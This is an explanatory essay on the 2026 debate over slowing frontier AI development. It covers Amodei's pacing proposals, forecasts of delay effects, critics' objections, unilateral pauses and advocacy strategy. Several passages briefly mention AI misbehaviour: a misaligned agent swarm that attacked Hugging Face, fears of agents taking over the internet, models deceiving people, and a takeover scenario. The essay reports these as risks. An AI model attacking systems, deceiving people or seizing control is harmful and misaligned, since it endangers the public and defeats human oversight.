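Staff at frontier companies made a milder request in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. They wrote that pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

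The signatories did not ask anyone to use the tools, so people who wanted an immediate slowdown and people who only wanted the option could both sign. By September the number of signatories had grown to 1,386. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, added a comment to *Pacing the Frontier* saying that the effort must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

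Amodei went further that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

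1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to study. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the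 risk.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access Anthropic promised in September becomes compulsory for every frontier company.
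- **A speed limit.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
- **Pacing.** The government blocks models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Under the framework Anthropic published in June, the government could stop a release but not a training run. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use too. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply with the rules.

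He still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that it will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers can't.

Competition from China is a weakness of the proposal. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, they could not slow down by two years and stay ahead unless China also slowed down. He hopes to preserve the lead partly through export controls on chips. If these fail, pacing needs an agreement with China and a way to verify compliance, just as a pause does. But if a rival cheats, a company or country loses less by slowing down a little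 than by pausing.

### What Anthropic's delay buys

Amodei announced voluntary steps along with the principles. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. No incident prompted the decision. More than 100 employees are moving from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

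Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Forecasters quickly estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

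| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
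| 60- to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he describes those for the longer wait as highly uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply one to each successive AI model while AI progress accelerates. The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Researchers also keep working during a waiting period, with the best AI model already in use, which is only a little weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they can't confirm each other.

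None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock's result is for a wait of 60 days. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and a two-year delay would require nearly a year.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that the delay sets Anthropic back substantially, even though the world gains only a few days. The estimates also leave out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, for instance, the delay could be much more valuable than three extra days. But nobody else has to wait. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

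### Objections from both sides

Lifland supports several of Amodei's principles and thinks a law should let governments block dangerous training, even though such decisions would be contentious. He mainly objects to the idea that a modest domestic slowdown could make the risk "very small". He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

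The mathematician Olle Häggström was much less polite. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the slower speed to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He calculated that if six more generations of Claude led to a takeover, a 14-day wait before each would delay it by 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

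Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the strategy behind the proposals, a "race to the top" in which Anthropic hopes its good practices will push rivals to copy them. Amodei admits that the strategy works best if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He strongly agrees with Amodei, however, about state laws and lawsuits.

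Other critics care more about who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to put off selling shares to the public. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to fail without government enforcement. He argues that evaluators paid well by the company or its investors would not be independent, while those earning a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

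The second essay meets part of this objection by proposing that the law require evaluators and testing, but it doesn't explain how to keep the evaluators independent. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defends the companies against a cruder charge, that they are inventing the danger for profit. He points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That is good evidence that the fear is real, but Karpf's complaint stands, because a sincere person can still favour rules that suit their own company.

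Some in the industry reject a slowdown altogether. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came out against slowing down two days before Amodei's September essay appeared. He had said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that safe development happens in the open. He also has a financial interest, since a slowdown could reduce sales of Nvidia's chips. Goertzel reports that the White House also pushed back. Other industry leaders sided with Amodei. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his essay within a day.

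### Whether one company should stop alone

In late 2026 the community argued about what a worried company should do if nobody joins it. Scott Alexander called one answer SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and wrote against it. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a global pause is the best plan but will probably not happen, so humanity needs a fallback. In the fallback, the companies that care most about alignment get well ahead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerous, and use their lead to work on safety. If they stop now, or their most worried employees resign, there may be no careful company left to carry it out.

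Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that the fallback amounts to an ordinary race for dominance. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that anyone who thinks they are the good side can reason this way, and that if everyone does, nobody slows down. Alexander replied that he also preferred an agreement among all governments, and that his second choice was a pause among the most careful companies. According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he accepted that those companies might fail to pause.

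Geoffrey Irving proposed something between these positions (Irving, 2026, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*). One company would stop training frontier models and move the staff who train them to alignment and products. If no other company followed, it would resume training. Irving thinks this is easier in one respect than promising to stop once others do, because the company can define the pause to suit its own teams and doesn't first have to interpret ambiguous signals from its rivals.

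Irving's version answers much of Alexander's argument, since the careful company would still exist if the pause failed. But the company would probably have lost some of its lead, and three months could be enough to lose all of it. The plan makes most sense if rivals are inclined to stop but waiting for someone else to go first. The public support for Amodei's September essay suggests that some might be, though a company can agree with an essay without committing to stop.

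### Asking for what legislators will accept

Other advocates start with laws that can pass. California's record supports them, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the milder SB 53 a year later. A modest law also puts in place reporting systems and trained officials that regulators can build on under a stricter law. Anthropic took this approach, backing transparency laws that Amodei considered insufficient, until it called for mandatory testing in June 2026.

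The choice depends on how likely each law is to pass. Suppose a transparency law would remove 5% of the risk and has a 60% chance of passing, while a strict testing law would remove 50% of the risk but has a 5% chance. The transparency law is then slightly better, because it would remove 3% of the risk on average, compared with 2.5% for the testing law. If the testing law's chance rose to 10%, it would remove 5% on average and would be the better law to ask for.

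A bill's chances can change quickly. In 2024 a bill weaker than mandatory testing failed in California. By September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating one that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Advocates who ask only for what seems possible may therefore be relying on an outdated estimate. They also have to assume that the legislature will return to the subject in time. In June, Amodei complained that legislation "moves very slowly", Axios reported. If he is right, people who expect powerful AI soon may get only one law before it arrives, and a weak one could use up the opportunity.

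Advocates could ask for both, with some groups demanding a ban and others offering legislators a compromise. In experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group increased support for a moderate one only when it used radical tactics, such as damaging property. Radical demands alone had no such effect, although people often assume that an extreme demand makes a compromise look reasonable. If AI is similar, calls for a ban won't automatically help a transparency bill, though nothing in these experiments suggests they would hurt it.

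### Whether asking for less is dishonest

Someone who wants a ban but lobbies for audits has to decide what to say when a legislator asks whether audits are enough. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a post from October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, criticized people who privately thought AGI development should stop but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible because they were afraid of looking extreme. Leahy and Alfour had met many such people. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, even if everything the person says is true.

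They also thought the tactic was self-defeating. Politicians judge the danger partly by what worried experts request, so a mild request makes the danger seem mild, and anyone who then openly asks for a halt looks like a lone extremist.

An advocate who thinks a worldwide pause would be best can reasonably and sincerely support a milder rule if they also think a partial pause would do harm. Two prominent members of the community published opinions of this kind the same week. Paul Christiano supported voluntary safety policies at companies, but wrote that a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, although it would be difficult and costly. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a partial pause.

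Both men supported a modest measure while admitting that they wanted more, which weakens the excuse that candour makes compromise impossible. Their example does not fully answer Leahy and Alfour, because a legislator who hears only the modest request will probably never read the forum post. For the legislator to judge the danger correctly, the advocate has to say in the meeting that the bill is a first step and explain what else they think is necessary.

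The employees' statement of July 2026 dealt with this better than the 2023 letter because signatories could add comments, which let readers see both what they had agreed on and how much further some of them would go. Seventy-six did so. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the cautious request and commented that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

Amodei's position is harder to judge. He says that stopping would be undesirable as well as infeasible, so by his own account he isn't hiding a wish for a halt. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risk acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz's reply is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, but not evidence that Amodei privately believes something else.

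### Whether funders backed research for too long

AI safety advocates also disagree about whether their donors should have funded public campaigns much earlier. In the 2023 debate, Holly Elmore, an activist who had begun leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, argued that supporters of a pause should take their case to the public, who already disliked AI. Astral Codex Ten noted that effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety work, had long preferred working with companies and regulators and were less confident about protests and advertising.

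Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy made the fullest complaint in a seven-part series in 2025. He argued that the field already had more policy ideas than it could use. Researchers would recommend a measure in a report and then move on, leaving behind what he called "orphaned policies", with nobody to draft a bill, find a sponsor and answer objections. He also thought that grantmakers had too little experience of politics to recognise good advocacy. His account of the orphaned policies may still be right, though he had an obvious interest in the conclusion because his organisation was running out of money.

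Donors had some good reasons for caution. American tax law restricts lobbying by charities and heavily taxes private foundations that pay for it directly. Early political spending had also gone badly. In 2022 a group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate with a background in AI policy. Flynn lost the primary, and Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in a fraud scandal that November. Advocates also seem to have needed more research, since the Center's own first bill set thresholds that would have covered thousands of harmless models.

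The sooner someone expects powerful AI, the less sense it makes to wait for research. A research programme that needs five years to produce a usable rule will probably finish in time if the median timeline is 20 years, but probably not if it is two. Funders who expected powerful AI in the 2040s could sensibly pay for research first, but those who expected it before 2030 should have started funding advocacy well before 2023, because campaigns take years to build the contacts needed to pass a law.

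The employees' statement lends some support to each side. By asking the government to develop the tools for a slowdown, the signatories implied that years of research had not yet produced them. But it also took a public campaign with more than a thousand names just to make the request. Donors have since become bolder. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was still less than a fifth of what AI investors and executives had committed to a rival group, Leading the Future.
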